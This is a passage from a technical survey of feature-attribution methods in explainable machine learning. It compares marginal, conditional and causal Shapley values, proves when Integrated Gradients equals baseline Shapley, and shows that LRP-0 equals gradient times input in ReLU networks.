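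A third case from the same paper shows the unused-feature effect on real data. A linear model predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey from features that included age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index had a marginal Shapley value of zero but a nonzero conditional one, because it correlates with the features in the model. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could help an auditor detect whether a model relies on proxies for a sensitive attribute that its developers left out, though they add that correlation analysis can do this too. Including body mass index in the attribution also lowered the conditional importance of the other features, so conditional attributions depend on which unused variables the analyst includes.

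*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which accounts for the causal relations between the real-world features. In the example with $f = x_1$ and correlation 0.8, the attributions depend on what causes the correlation. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, setting $x_2$ to 2 raises the expected $x_1$ to 1.6, and the attributions are $(0.2, 0.8)$, as in the conditional case. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, or a hidden third factor causes both, setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$, and the attributions are $(1, 0)$. However, the user has to know the causal structure, which usually cannot be inferred from the data alone.

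Recent work mostly accepts that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) says so explicitly, uses marginal replacement by default and examines conditional replacement separately. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) presents the arguments for both and mainly uses conditional values. In practice, the choice often depends on the software. According to *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025), the popular shap package computes mainly marginal values and the shapr package conditional ones. A user who runs both on the same linear regression with correlated features should expect different answers, even with perfect estimation.

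Analysts may also find the simpler rule easier to follow. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated the variant that draws each absent feature separately from its own distribution as the clearest. On a linear model, that variant is identical to ordinary marginal Shapley.

### Making the features independent first

Chen and colleagues hoped to avoid the dilemma by re-expressing the model in terms of independent underlying factors, for which both variants agree. In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) take a similar approach, but they measure the importance of features across a population rather than for single predictions. They map the correlated features to independent ones, measure the importance of those, and assign it back to the original features. For a linear model with Gaussian features, the method reproduces a known way of dividing the explained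 variance.

Applied to $f = x_1$ with correlation 0.8, that division gives 0.68 of the variance to $x_1$ and 0.32 to $x_2$. A Shapley division of the variance based on conditional expectations gives the same two numbers in this example. So the marginal and conditional variants agree on the independent factors, but translating the result back into the original features again gives credit to $x_2$, which $f$ does not use. Du and colleagues recommend their scores for describing how several correlated measurements carry a shared signal, and advise against using them to choose which features to keep.

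For that second task, they point to two common methods. One refits the model without a feature, and the other reshuffles the feature while preserving its dependence on the others. They prove that under squared error both methods measure the variance that a feature explains beyond all the others. In the example, this is 0.36 for $x_1$, since $x_2$ already predicts the other 0.64, and zero for $x_2$. If the features were independent, the value for $x_1$ would be 1.

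Some "marginal" and "conditional" notions still differ when features are independent. *Null importance* (2026) compares two ways a feature can be irrelevant to an outcome: it may be uninformative on its own (marginal irrelevance), or uninformative once the other features are known (conditional irrelevance). With independent features, conditional irrelevance implies marginal irrelevance, but not the reverse. For example, if the outcome records whether two independent fair coin tosses match, neither toss alone is informative about the outcome, but together they determine it. This cannot happen in a linear model with independent features and independent noise, because a feature with a nonzero weight always shifts the expected outcome by itself.

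## Additive and multilinear models: where Integrated Gradients equals the Shapley value

A linear model adds up terms of the form $w_i x_i$. An additive function is more general, because each term can be any function of its own feature:

$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n).$$

IG and baseline Shapley agree on additive functions, $\sum_i f_i(x_i)$. Statisticians fit these as generalised additive models, which are popular because plotting each $f_i$ shows what its feature does. The two methods also agree on products of different features, such as price times quantity. Sun and Sundararajan proved that sums of these two kinds of term are the only functions on which the methods agree for every baseline and input.

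### Additive functions

Sun and Sundararajan show that three conditions leave only one possible attribution for an additive function. The conditions are completeness, additivity (the attributions for a sum of two functions are the sums of the separate attributions) and the dummy condition (a feature that the function does not use gets zero). By additivity, feature $i$ receives the sum of what it would receive for $f_1$, for $f_2$ and so on. It gets nothing for any $f_j$ with $j \neq i$, because those terms do not use it. For $f_i$, every other feature gets zero, so completeness gives the whole change to feature $i$:

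$$a_i = f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i).$$

IG and baseline Shapley meet all three conditions. Occlusion is not complete in general, but on an additive function it gives the same attributions because the other terms cancel. DeepLIFT also gives these attributions if the network computes each $f_i$ in a separate branch, because DeepLIFT is complete on each branch.

IG is complete only if the function has no jumps. If $f_i$ steps from 0 to 1 somewhere between the baseline and the input, its slope is zero almost everywhere, so IG gives 0 while baseline Shapley gives 1. Tree-based models consist entirely of such steps, even when they are additive. For this reason, *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) recommends baseline Shapley as more widely applicable.

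For an additive function, the correct attribution to $x_i$ from a zero baseline is $h(x_i) = f_i(x_i) - f_i(0)$. Gradient times input gives $x_i f_i'(x_i)$, which is usually wrong. The two agree at every input only if $x_i h'(x_i) = h(x_i)$, whose solutions are straight lines through the origin, possibly with a different slope on each side of zero. This includes a ReLU without a bias. It excludes cubics such as the second term of $f = x_1 + x_2^3$. At $(2, 1)$, the correct attribution for this function is $(2, 1)$, but gradient times input gives $(2, 3)$, which reverses the ranking.

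If absent features come from data instead of a single baseline, the attribution changes to

$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[f_i(X_i)].$$

*QuadraSHAP* (2026) notes that marginal Shapley values are averages of baseline Shapley values, with each data point serving as the baseline in turn. Averaging $f_i(x_i) - f_i(x'_i)$ over those baselines gives $f_i(x_i)$ minus the average of $f_i$. If $f_i$ is nonlinear, subtracting its value at the average input instead can change the sign of the attribution. Suppose one term is $e^{-2x_3}$ and $x_3$ is uniform between $-1$ and 2, as in a simulation by Feng and colleagues. The term equals 0.37 at the mean input of 0.5, but its mean is 1.23 because it grows quickly as $x_3$ becomes more negative. At $x_3 = 0$ the term is 1, so baseline Shapley from the mean input gives $1 - 0.37 = 0.63$, whereas marginal Shapley gives $1 - 1.23 = -0.23$.

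Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that the formula holds however strongly the features depend on one another. Plotting a feature's marginal Shapley value against the feature's value, for many inputs to an additive model, therefore recovers the curve $f_i$, shifted by a constant. For a model with interactions, the points scatter because the attribution also depends on the other features. Bordt and von Luxburg found such a scatter for age in a nearest-neighbour classifier that predicts income.

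### Products of different features

A multilinear function is a sum of products in which no feature has a power above one, such as $3x_1x_2 - x_2x_3x_4$. To compare IG and baseline Shapley on it, it helps to write both as integrals along a path $\gamma(t)$ that leads from $x'$ to $x$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1:

$$a_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt.$$

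With two features, the baseline and the input are opposite corners of a rectangle. IG follows the diagonal. Baseline Shapley averages the attributions from two paths along the edges, one that changes $x_1$ first and one that changes $x_2$ first. With $n$ features there are $n!$ edge paths, one for each ordering. Only one feature changes along each edge, so the integral of its partial derivative there is the difference between the outputs at the two ends.

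Now take the product $f = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n$. Its slope in direction $i$ is the product of the other features, so

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i}\big[(1-t)\,x'_j + t\,x_j\big]\,dt.$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each set $S$ of other features. The features in $S$ contribute $t\,x_j$ and the rest contribute $(1-t)\,x'_j$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \left[\int_0^1 t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-1-|S|}\,dt\right] (x_i - x'_i)\prod_{j\in S}x_j\prod_{j\notin S\cup\{i\}}x'_j.$$

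The integral equals the Shapley weight, $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!/n!$. The product of the remaining factors is the change in the original product when feature $i$ joins $S$. The sum is therefore the baseline Shapley value. Both methods are linear in the model, so they also agree on any weighted sum of such products plus an additive function.

To see why the weights match, suppose each feature switches from its baseline value to its actual value at an independent random time, uniform between 0 and 1. The features then switch in a uniformly random order, as in the definition of the Shapley value. At time $t$ each has switched with probability $t$, so its expected value is $(1-t)x'_j + t x_j$, which is also its value on IG's straight line. The expected product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values, so the line and the random orderings give the same slope on average. This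 argument fails for a term like $x_j^2$, because the expected value of a square is generally not the square of the expected value.

For two features, the attribution to $x_1$ is its change times the average of the old and new values of the other feature:

$$(x_1 - x'_1)\,\frac{x_2 + x'_2}{2}.$$

For three features it is

$$(x_1 - x'_1)\,\frac{2x_2x_3 + 2x'_2x'_3 + x_2x'_3 + x'_2x_3}{6}.$$

For the firm whose spending on a foreign good rose by 86, this attributes $1 \cdot 51.5/6 \approx 8.6$ to the amount. Averaging over the six orderings of amount, price and exchange rate therefore reproduces the IG result. The agreement also saves computation. Computing a Shapley value normally requires the function's output for all $2^n$ sets of features, but Sun and Sundararajan give a procedure that takes about $n^2$ steps for each product in the function.

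Sun and Sundararajan proved that on a multilinear function, every method that integrates along paths on which no feature reverses direction is a weighted average over feature orderings. If the method also treats all features alike and does not depend on their units or zero points, the weights must be equal, which makes it baseline Shapley.

Multilinear functions are common in accounting. For example, an investment portfolio returns $\sum_i r_i w_i$, where $w_i$ is the amount in asset class $i$ and $r_i$ is its return. Analysts who compare a portfolio with a benchmark usually report the effect of different amounts, the effect of different returns, and a leftover term, which is the product of the two differences. IG and baseline Shapley both split this term equally between the amount and the return.

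However, even when two methods agree, their answer can depend heavily on how the analyst writes the function. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser who buys 100 clicks from search pages at \$1 each and 100 from other websites at \$0.01. Later it buys 100 search clicks at \$2 and 10,000 website clicks at \$0.02, so spending rises from \$101 to \$400. Both prices doubled, and if the analyst treats them as separate variables, the search price gets \$100 of the increase and the website price gets \$50.50. But the average price per click fell from 50.5 cents to about 4 cents, because most clicks now come from the cheaper websites. If the analyst writes spending as total clicks times average price, the average price gets about $-\$2{,}397$. IG and baseline Shapley agree in both cases, so the analyst cannot use their agreement to decide which variables to use.

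*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) raises another objection. If the features are independent with mean zero and the model is their product, each of the $d$ features has a Shapley value of $f(x)/d$, whatever its value. At $(1, 2, 10)$, all three features get $20/3$. The paper argues that Shapley values make sense for additive models but give little information about how the output of a product would respond to a change in one feature. IG from a zero baseline gives the same equal split, so the objection applies to it too.

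### Why no other functions qualify

A function with enough continuous derivatives is the sum of an additive and a multilinear function if and only if

$$\frac{\partial^3 f}{\partial x_i^2\,\partial x_j} = 0 \qquad\text{for all } i \neq j.$$

Additive functions satisfy this condition because their mixed derivative with respect to any two different features is zero, and multilinear functions satisfy it because their second derivative with respect to any single feature is zero. For the converse, the condition implies that the second derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_1$ depends only on $x_1$, so $f = G(x_1) + x_1 h + p$, where $h$ and $p$ do not involve $x_1$. The condition also implies that $h$ is multilinear and that $p$ satisfies the same condition with one feature fewer, so we can repeat the argument on $p$ until no features remain.

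It remains to show that agreement forces these derivatives to vanish. Start with two features and draw the rectangle between baseline and input, with $x_1$ running to the right and $x_2$ upwards. The diagonal cuts it into an upper triangle $T_1$ and a lower triangle $T_2$. Write $f_{12}$ for the mixed derivative $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1 \partial x_2$. Green's theorem converts the integral of $f_{12}$ over each triangle into an integral along the triangle's boundary:

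$$\begin{aligned}
\int_{T_1} f_{12} &= \mathrm{IG}_2 - (\text{change in } f \text{ up the left edge}),\\
\int_{T_2} f_{12} &= (\text{change in } f \text{ up the right edge}) - \mathrm{IG}_2.
\end{aligned}$$

Baseline Shapley for feature 2 is the average of the changes up the two edges. Subtracting one line from the other therefore gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_2 - \phi_2 = \frac12\left(\int_{T_1} f_{12} - \int_{T_2} f_{12}\right).$$

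The methods agree on a given rectangle exactly when the mixed derivative has the same integral over both triangles. For $x_1x_2$ the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so the integrals are equal because the triangles have equal areas. For $x_1^2x_2$ it is $2x_1$, which increases with $x_1$, and the lower triangle has more of its area at large $x_1$. On the unit square the integral is $2/3$ over the lower triangle and $1/3$ over the upper one, so IG attributes $1/3$ to feature 2, while baseline Shapley attributes $1/2$.

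If the methods agree for all baselines and inputs, $f_{12}$ must have the same integral over both triangles of every rectangle. Each rectangle contains two half-sized ones along its diagonal. Subtracting their triangles from the large ones leaves the upper-left and lower-right quarters, so $f_{12}$ has the same integral over both quarters. Since this holds for rectangles of any size, $f_{12}$ has the same value at any two points where one lies below and to the right of the other. For any two points, there is a third below and to the right of both, so $f_{12}$ is constant. With more than two features, the same argument applies when all but $x_i$ and $x_j$ are fixed. Their mixed derivative therefore depends on neither, which is the condition on third derivatives.

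Every quadratic function meets the condition, because $x_i^2$ is additive and $x_ix_j$ is multilinear. So for any smooth model, the disagreement begins with the cubic terms of its Taylor series around the baseline. With two features and $\Delta_i = x_i - x'_i$, the leading term is

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 - \phi_1 \approx \frac{\Delta_1\Delta_2}{12}\left(\Delta_1\frac{\partial^3 f}{\partial x_1^2\partial x_2} - \Delta_2\frac{\partial^3 f}{\partial x_1\partial x_2^2}\right).$$

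Doubling the distance from the baseline multiplies this difference by eight. Agreement near the baseline is therefore weak evidence for agreement far away.

If $f$ is the sum of an additive function and a multilinear one, the theorem implies that IG equals baseline Shapley with any data point as the baseline. Averaging IG over all these baselines therefore gives marginal Shapley. IG with the mean of the data as its only baseline generally gives a different result.

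### Fixing the baseline

The proof uses rectangles all over the input space, so it requires the two methods to agree for every baseline. In cost sharing, where both methods originated, demand always starts at zero, and Sun and Sundararajan note that their argument does not apply in that setting. With the baseline fixed at zero, the methods agree on more functions.

The two methods are easiest to compare one monomial $x_1^{m_1}\cdots x_n^{m_n}$ at a time. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that from a zero baseline, IG divides the monomial's value in proportion to the exponents. Along the line from zero to $x$, the slope with respect to $x_i$ is $m_i t^{m-1}$ times the monomial's final value divided by $x_i$, where $m$ is the sum of the exponents. Multiplying by $x_i$ and integrating over $t$ gives feature $i$ the fraction $m_i/m$. Baseline Shapley gives equal shares to all the features in the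 monomial, because the monomial is zero until the last of them is switched from zero to its actual value, and in a random ordering each is equally likely to be last. For $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$, IG gives $(2/3, 1/3)$ and baseline Shapley gives $(1/2, 1/2)$.

The two rules agree on a monomial only if all the features in it have the same exponent. For a polynomial $f = \sum_m c_m x^m$, in which $k_m$ features appear in the monomial $x^m$, the difference for feature $i$ is

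$$\mathrm{IG}_i - \phi_i = \sum_{m:\, m_i > 0} c_m\left(\frac{m_i}{m_1 + \dots + m_n} - \frac{1}{k_m}\right)x^m.$$

For a polynomial $f$, the difference between a feature's IG and baseline Shapley attributions from a zero baseline is also a polynomial, so it is zero at every input only if all its coefficients are zero. The two methods therefore agree at all inputs exactly when every monomial in $f$ has equal exponents on the features it contains. The polynomial $x_1^3 + x_1^2x_2^2 + x_2x_3$ meets this condition, but adding $x_1^2x_2$ would break the agreement because its exponents differ.

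The class shrinks if the baseline can move. To use another baseline, one rewrites the polynomial in terms of the distances from it. The function $x_1^2x_2^2$ has equal exponents at zero. Around the baseline $(1, 0)$, with $u = x_1 - 1$ and $v = x_2$, it becomes

$$(1+u)^2v^2 = v^2 + 2uv^2 + u^2v^2.$$

The middle term now has unequal exponents. At the input $(2,1)$, where $u = v = 1$, the two methods divide the output as follows.

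| Term | Value | Integrated Gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v^2$ | $1$ | $(0,\ 1)$ | $(0,\ 1)$ |
| $2uv^2$ | $2$ | $(2/3,\ 4/3)$ | $(1,\ 1)$ |
| $u^2v^2$ | $1$ | $(1/2,\ 1/2)$ | $(1/2,\ 1/2)$ |
| Total | $4$ | $(7/6,\ 17/6)$ | $(3/2,\ 5/2)$ |

Moving the baseline of a multilinear function never causes this problem, because replacing $x_i$ by $u_i$ plus a constant cannot create a square.

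Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, found another family of functions on which the methods agree. They first rescale each feature so that the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. IG and baseline Shapley coincide if the rescaled function is a product in which the same function $h$ applies to each feature, or a sum of such products. Swapping two features in such a product leaves it the same, so by symmetry both methods must divide the product's change from baseline to input equally among its features.

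This result is narrower than it looks because the rescaling depends on the input as well as the baseline. For $e^{x_1+x_2} = e^{x_1}e^{x_2}$ with a zero baseline, the same function applies to both rescaled features at $(1,1)$, and the methods agree. At $(1,2)$, the rescaled factors are different functions, $e^{z_1}$ and $e^{2z_2}$, and IG gives $(6.36, 12.72)$ while baseline Shapley gives $(7.21, 11.88)$. Hama and colleagues acknowledge that the interactions they cover are quite special.

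### Which split is better

For $x_1^{100}x_2$, IG gives $x_1$ a share of $100/101$ and baseline Shapley gives it half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, and their earlier paper *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) calls it counterintuitive given the known form of the function. One can justify the IG split by treating the function as a product of 101 separate factors, 100 of which are copies of $x_1$. Each factor gets an equal share, so $x_1$ gets 100 of the 101 shares.

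*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) turns this intuition into an algorithm. It divides each feature's move from baseline to input into $m$ small steps, computes Shapley values with each step as a player, and sums them for each feature. With $m = 1$ this is baseline Shapley. Belahcen and Mussard prove that for smooth functions the method converges to IG as $m$ grows. This happens because, as Sun and Sundararajan had explained, a random walk through a fine grid, moving one feature at a time, stays close to the diagonal. For the product in $x_1x_2^2 + x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, 50 steps per feature already give $x_1$ a share of 0.333 and $x_2$ a share of 0.667.

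Belahcen and Mussard describe these shares as the ground truth and the equal split as biased. This is circular, since they obtain the ground truth from the IG integral. The equal split can also be justified. If the dataset recorded $s = x_2^2$ instead of $x_2$, the same model would be $x_1s$, and IG would give equal shares. Baseline Shapley gives equal shares under either encoding because it uses only the model's outputs at the corners. IG also uses how the output grows along the line, whose shape depends on the scale used to measure the features. This dependence may be appropriate for a quantity like dose, where intermediate values on the recorded scale mean something, but it is harder to defend for an arbitrary score.

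### Owen's multilinear extension

IG and the Shapley value have a deeper connection, which does not require the model to be multilinear. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, started from any cooperative game $v$, which assigns a value to each set of players, and extended it to a function on the whole cube $[0,1]^n$:

$$F(p) = \sum_{S\subseteq N}\left[\prod_{j\in S}p_j\prod_{j\notin S}(1-p_j)\right]v(S).$$

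If each player $j$ joins independently with probability $p_j$, this is the expected value of the group that forms. $F$ is linear in each $p_j$, and at the corners, where every player is certainly in or certainly out, it equals $v$. Owen showed that

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

The right-hand side is IG applied to $F$, with all zeros as the baseline and all ones as the input. So every Shapley value is an IG attribution of some function, although usually not of the model itself.

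For baseline Shapley, $F$ is the multilinear interpolation of the model's outputs at the corners of the box between baseline and input. If we rescale the features so that this box is the unit cube, baseline Shapley equals the IG attribution of $F$. Because IG is additive, the difference between the model's IG and baseline Shapley attributions is IG applied to the model minus $F$. The two methods can therefore disagree when the model differs from $F$ inside the box. For example, if the model is $x_1^2x_2$ on the unit square, $F$ is $x_1x_2$, because squaring does not change 0 or 1.

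The same reasoning covers categorical features, which have no values between, say, "renter" and "owner". A common way to apply IG to them is to interpolate linearly between the model's outputs for the two categories. If all the changing features are interpolated this way, the interpolated model is $F$, so IG equals baseline Shapley.

Owen's formula also makes it possible to estimate Shapley values by sampling, because the derivative at $(t, \dots, t)$ is the expected change in value when $i$ joins a group that each other player has joined with probability $t$. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) builds on this approach. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) instead stores the coefficients of a multilinear function in a compressed form that avoids listing every set of features. *The multilinear extension and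 the coalition structure value* (1993) adapts Owen's integral to games whose players belong to fixed groups.

### How large the differences are

Feng and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value on simulated tabular data. Their additive test function had five terms, including a cubic and an exponential. They fitted a ReLU network to 10,000 noisy samples and explained 100 random inputs, using the midpoint of the data as the baseline. The methods must agree exactly on the true function, but they differed slightly on the fitted network because it only approximates an additive function.

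Their other test function included interactions:

$$\sum_{i=1}^8 x_i + x_1x_2 + 0.5\,x_3x_4^2 + 2\max(x_5,x_6) + 1.5\,|x_7+x_8|.$$

Here the methods differ on the true function for every feature except $x_1$ and $x_2$, and fitting a network did not make the differences substantially larger. Feng and colleagues conclude that the differences are not excessive and that users can choose a method based on convenience.

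Their histograms show the differences but not the size of the attributions, but we can calculate both from the formula for the test function. For $0.5\,x_3x_4^2$ the gap is $(x_3 - 0.5)(x_4-0.5)^2/12$. Every feature lies between $-1$ and 2, so the gap is at most 0.28, at a point where the whole term changes by 3.94 from its baseline value. This supports their conclusion. The gap can be much larger for $2\max(x_5,x_6)$. If $x_5 = 2$ and $x_6$ is just below 2, this term is 3 above its baseline value. IG gives all 3 to $x_5$, while baseline Shapley gives each feature about 1.5. If $x_6$ then rises just above $x_5$, IG moves the whole amount to $x_6$ and baseline Shapley hardly changes. So the two methods can differ greatly for particular inputs even if the typical difference is small. (Feng and colleagues give $x_1 + x_2 > 0$ as the condition for IG to credit the first feature, which must be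 a slip for $x_1 - x_2 > 0$.)

Belahcen and Mussard measured how often the choice changes a ranking, using boosted decision trees and the German Credit dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. For 138 applicants with low scores, they found a changed version of the application that would score well, and divided the improvement among the changed features. Their stepwise method ranked the features differently from baseline Shapley in 17 cases, or 12.3%. On average only 2.5 features changed per applicant, so there were few possible rankings, and the rate could be higher when more features change.

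Belahcen and Mussard computed one applicant's score from three models combined, and the improvement was 0.657. The stepwise method with five steps raised the share of the checking account from 0.333 to 0.439 and lowered that of credit history from 0.177 to 0.093. Much of the shift came from the interaction between these two features, which the stepwise method split into 0.114 and 0.018 instead of equally. Belahcen and Mussard propose linear interpolation for categorical features, but applying it to both features would have produced an equal split, so the calculation must have treated at least one of them as a number with meaningful intermediate values.

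Belahcen and Mussard compared a stepwise ranking with baseline Shapley on handwritten digits, and the two methods mostly selected the same pixels. They took an image of a 1 and replaced its pixels with those of a 7, starting with the most important ones. The classifier's probability for 7 reached one half after four replacements with the stepwise ranking and after five with baseline Shapley.

Hama and colleagues looked for a setting where IG could replace a Shapley value that takes too much computation. Their Shapley value doesn't require access to the model. They define $v(S)$ as the average prediction among people in the data who resemble the person of interest on the features in $S$. To apply IG, they lower the weight of dissimilar people gradually instead of removing them at once. The result is a ratio of two multilinear functions, which is not itself multilinear, but they prove that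 it is nearly multilinear over almost all of the cube when the number of features is much larger than the logarithm of the number of data points.

This is weaker support than it seems. In the region where the approximation holds, dissimilar people have almost no weight left, so the average is already close to its final value. Most of the change that the attributions divide happens earlier on the diagonal, outside that region. The proven bound is also too loose to be informative for their 16-feature example from particle physics. There they found that the two methods were almost equally good at ranking features by their effect on the prediction, which does not require the attributions to be equal.

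## ReLU networks: why relevance propagation equals gradient times input

IG and baseline Shapley depend only on the function a model computes, while LRP and DeepLIFT also use the network's weights and hidden activations. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), which introduced LRP, stresses that the method differs from partial derivatives and does not need differentiable activation functions. Yet on a network whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, LRP-0 gives feature $i$ exactly $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, which is gradient times input. The proof works with or without biases, provided the LRP rule includes the bias in its denominator. Some papers leave it out, so published statements about when the result holds contradict each other.

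### The proof, layer by layer

As before, $z_j$ is the weighted sum that unit $j$ computes, including its bias, and $a_j = \sigma(z_j)$ is its activation. Suppose that in some layer the relevance of every unit is its activation times a coefficient, $R_j = a_j c_j$. This holds at the output, where $R = f(x)$ and the coefficient is 1. LRP-0 then gives unit $i$ in the layer below

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}a_i}{z_j}\,a_j c_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ji}\,\frac{\sigma(z_j)}{z_j}\,c_j.$$

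This is again an activation times a coefficient, so the argument repeats down to the input. Ordinary backpropagation computes derivatives by nearly the same recursion:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i} = \sum_j w_{ji}\,\sigma'(z_j)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}.$$

Both recursions start from 1 at the output and differ only in the factor at the activation function. LRP-0 is therefore backpropagation with $\sigma(z)/z$ in place of $\sigma'(z)$, followed by multiplication with the input (Proposition 1 of Ancona and colleagues).

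For an active ReLU, $\sigma(z)/z = z/z = 1$, and the slope is also 1. For an inactive one, $\sigma(z)/z = 0/z = 0$, and the slope is also 0. The coefficients are therefore the true derivatives, and $R_i = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ at the input. (At exactly $z = 0$ neither factor exists, and software normally uses zero for both.)

Shrikumar and colleagues proved this in 2016 by noting that the activation in each denominator cancels against the same activation in the layer above. Kindermans and colleagues gave the same argument that year and included max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several activations. The identity still holds there because both the gradient and LRP assign everything to the unit with the largest activation.

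Bach and colleagues added the stabiliser $\varepsilon$ because dividing by a small $z_j$ could make relevances unbounded. The cancellation removes this problem in a ReLU network. There, $R_j$ already contains the factor $a_j = z_j$, so the ratio $R_j/z_j$ is just the derivative $c_j$. Computing gradient times input directly gives the result for $\varepsilon \to 0$ without any unstable division.

Shrikumar and colleagues state the identity for all piecewise linear activation functions, which is too broad. $\sigma(z)/z$ equals $\sigma'(z)$ everywhere only if $\sigma$ is a straight line through the origin on each side of zero. Leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope below zero, meets this condition, but a unit that clips its input to between 0 and 1 does not. At $x = 2$ the clipping unit's output is 1 and its slope is 0, so LRP-0 gives the feature $2 \cdot \tfrac12 = 1$ and gradient times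 input gives 0. If we build the same function from two ReLUs, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, both methods give 0.

However, two ReLU networks that compute the same function have the same gradient, except at points on a kink, and therefore the same LRP-0 attributions, even if they are built differently. Any measured difference between LRP-0 and gradient times input on a ReLU network must come from the treatment of biases, the stabiliser or a different rule in some layers.

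The identity also partly explains how LRP heatmaps look. Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden ReLUs on handwritten digits, with black pixels set to 0, and added increasing noise to the images. The LRP-0 heatmaps were very crisp without noise and got worse as the noise increased. They say the crispness comes partly from multiplying by the input, which makes the attribution of every black pixel zero regardless of how the network uses that pixel.

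### An example with a bias

Take the network

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

at the input $(2, 1)$. The hidden units have $z_1 = 3$ and $z_2 = 2$, so both are active and the output is $3 + 2\cdot 2 = 7$. The gradient is $(2 + 2,\ -1 + 2) = (4, 1)$, and gradient times input is $(8, 1)$.

LRP-0 starts with a relevance of 7 at the output and passes 3 to the first hidden unit and 4 to the second, in proportion to their contributions. The first unit received 4 from $x_1$ and $-1$ from $x_2$. These add up to 3, which equals its relevance, so it passes back the same amounts. The second unit received 2 from $x_1$, 1 from $x_2$ and $-1$ from its bias, which add up to 2. Its relevance is 4, so it doubles each amount, passing 4 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$ and leaving $-2$ with the bias. The features' total relevances are $(8, 1)$, as the proof requires.

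The features' attributions sum to 9, not 7. In general, a ReLU network is a single affine function within each linear region, and its output there is

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}.$$

The second sum is the total contribution of the biases, which is $-1 \cdot 2 = -2$ in the example. The input relevances add up to $f(x)$ exactly when this sum is zero. It is always zero in a network without biases, but it can also be zero because positive and negative contributions cancel. For $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ at $x = 2$, the output and gradient times input are both 4. The attribution is still not complete relative to a zero baseline, because $f(0) = 1$ and it would have to equal $f(2) - f(0) = 3$.

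### Two conventions for the bias

Bach and colleagues include the bias in the denominator, so the fraction $b_j/z_j$ of each unit's relevance goes to the bias. They say the bias absorbs this relevance, or injects relevance if the fraction is negative. Kindermans and colleagues get the same rule by treating the bias as an extra input whose activation is always 1. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024) and *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) also put the bias in the denominator. With this convention, LRP-0 equals gradient times input for any biases.

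The other convention divides by $\sum_i w_{ji}a_i$ alone. The inputs of each unit then share its whole relevance, so the features' attributions add up to $f(x)$. In the example, the second hidden unit divides its relevance of 4 between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the ratio 2 to 1, and the resulting attributions, $(6.67, 0.33)$, no longer equal gradient times input.

The two conventions are closely related. Bach and colleagues mention that one can hand the bias's relevance back to the inputs. Doing so in proportion to the inputs' contributions gives

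$$\frac{w_{ji}a_i}{z_j}\left(1 + \frac{b_j}{z_j - b_j}\right) = \frac{w_{ji}a_i}{z_j - b_j},$$

which is the rule without the bias in the denominator. Handing it back in equal parts would give $(7, 0)$ in the example.

The survey by Sarpong and Commey says that LRP-epsilon reduces to gradient times input on ReLU networks without biases, and that the reduction fails when biases are present. This is correct for the rule that they print, which has no bias in the denominator. But they attribute the result to Ancona and colleagues, whose Proposition 3 has no such condition for gradient times input. It requires a network without biases only for a separate claim, that LRP equals DeepLIFT. (Ancona and colleagues' printed rule puts $b_j$ inside the sum over inputs, which would count it once per input. Their proof counts it once.)

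The papers also seem to contradict each other about conservation, because they add up different things. Shrikumar and colleagues include the bias's share in the total, and write that conservation requires the bias in the denominator. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) counts only the inputs' shares, and says in effect that biases prevent conservation. It recommends, for example, training with all biases at zero if one wants exact conservation.

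Leaving the bias out of the denominator breaks the identity and can also give an attribution the wrong sign. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(3 - x)$ at $x = 1$, the output is 2 and the feature lowers it, so gradient times input is $-1$. Without the bias in the denominator, the feature gets the entire 2, because there is no other input to share it with. The division can also become unstable. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 1)$ at $(1, 0.99)$, the output is 1.01, but the two contributions nearly cancel, so the denominator is 0.01 and the attributions are 101 and $-99.99$. In LRP-0 the denominator cancels with the unit's activation, but here the activation stays near 1 as the denominator goes to zero.

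### DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients

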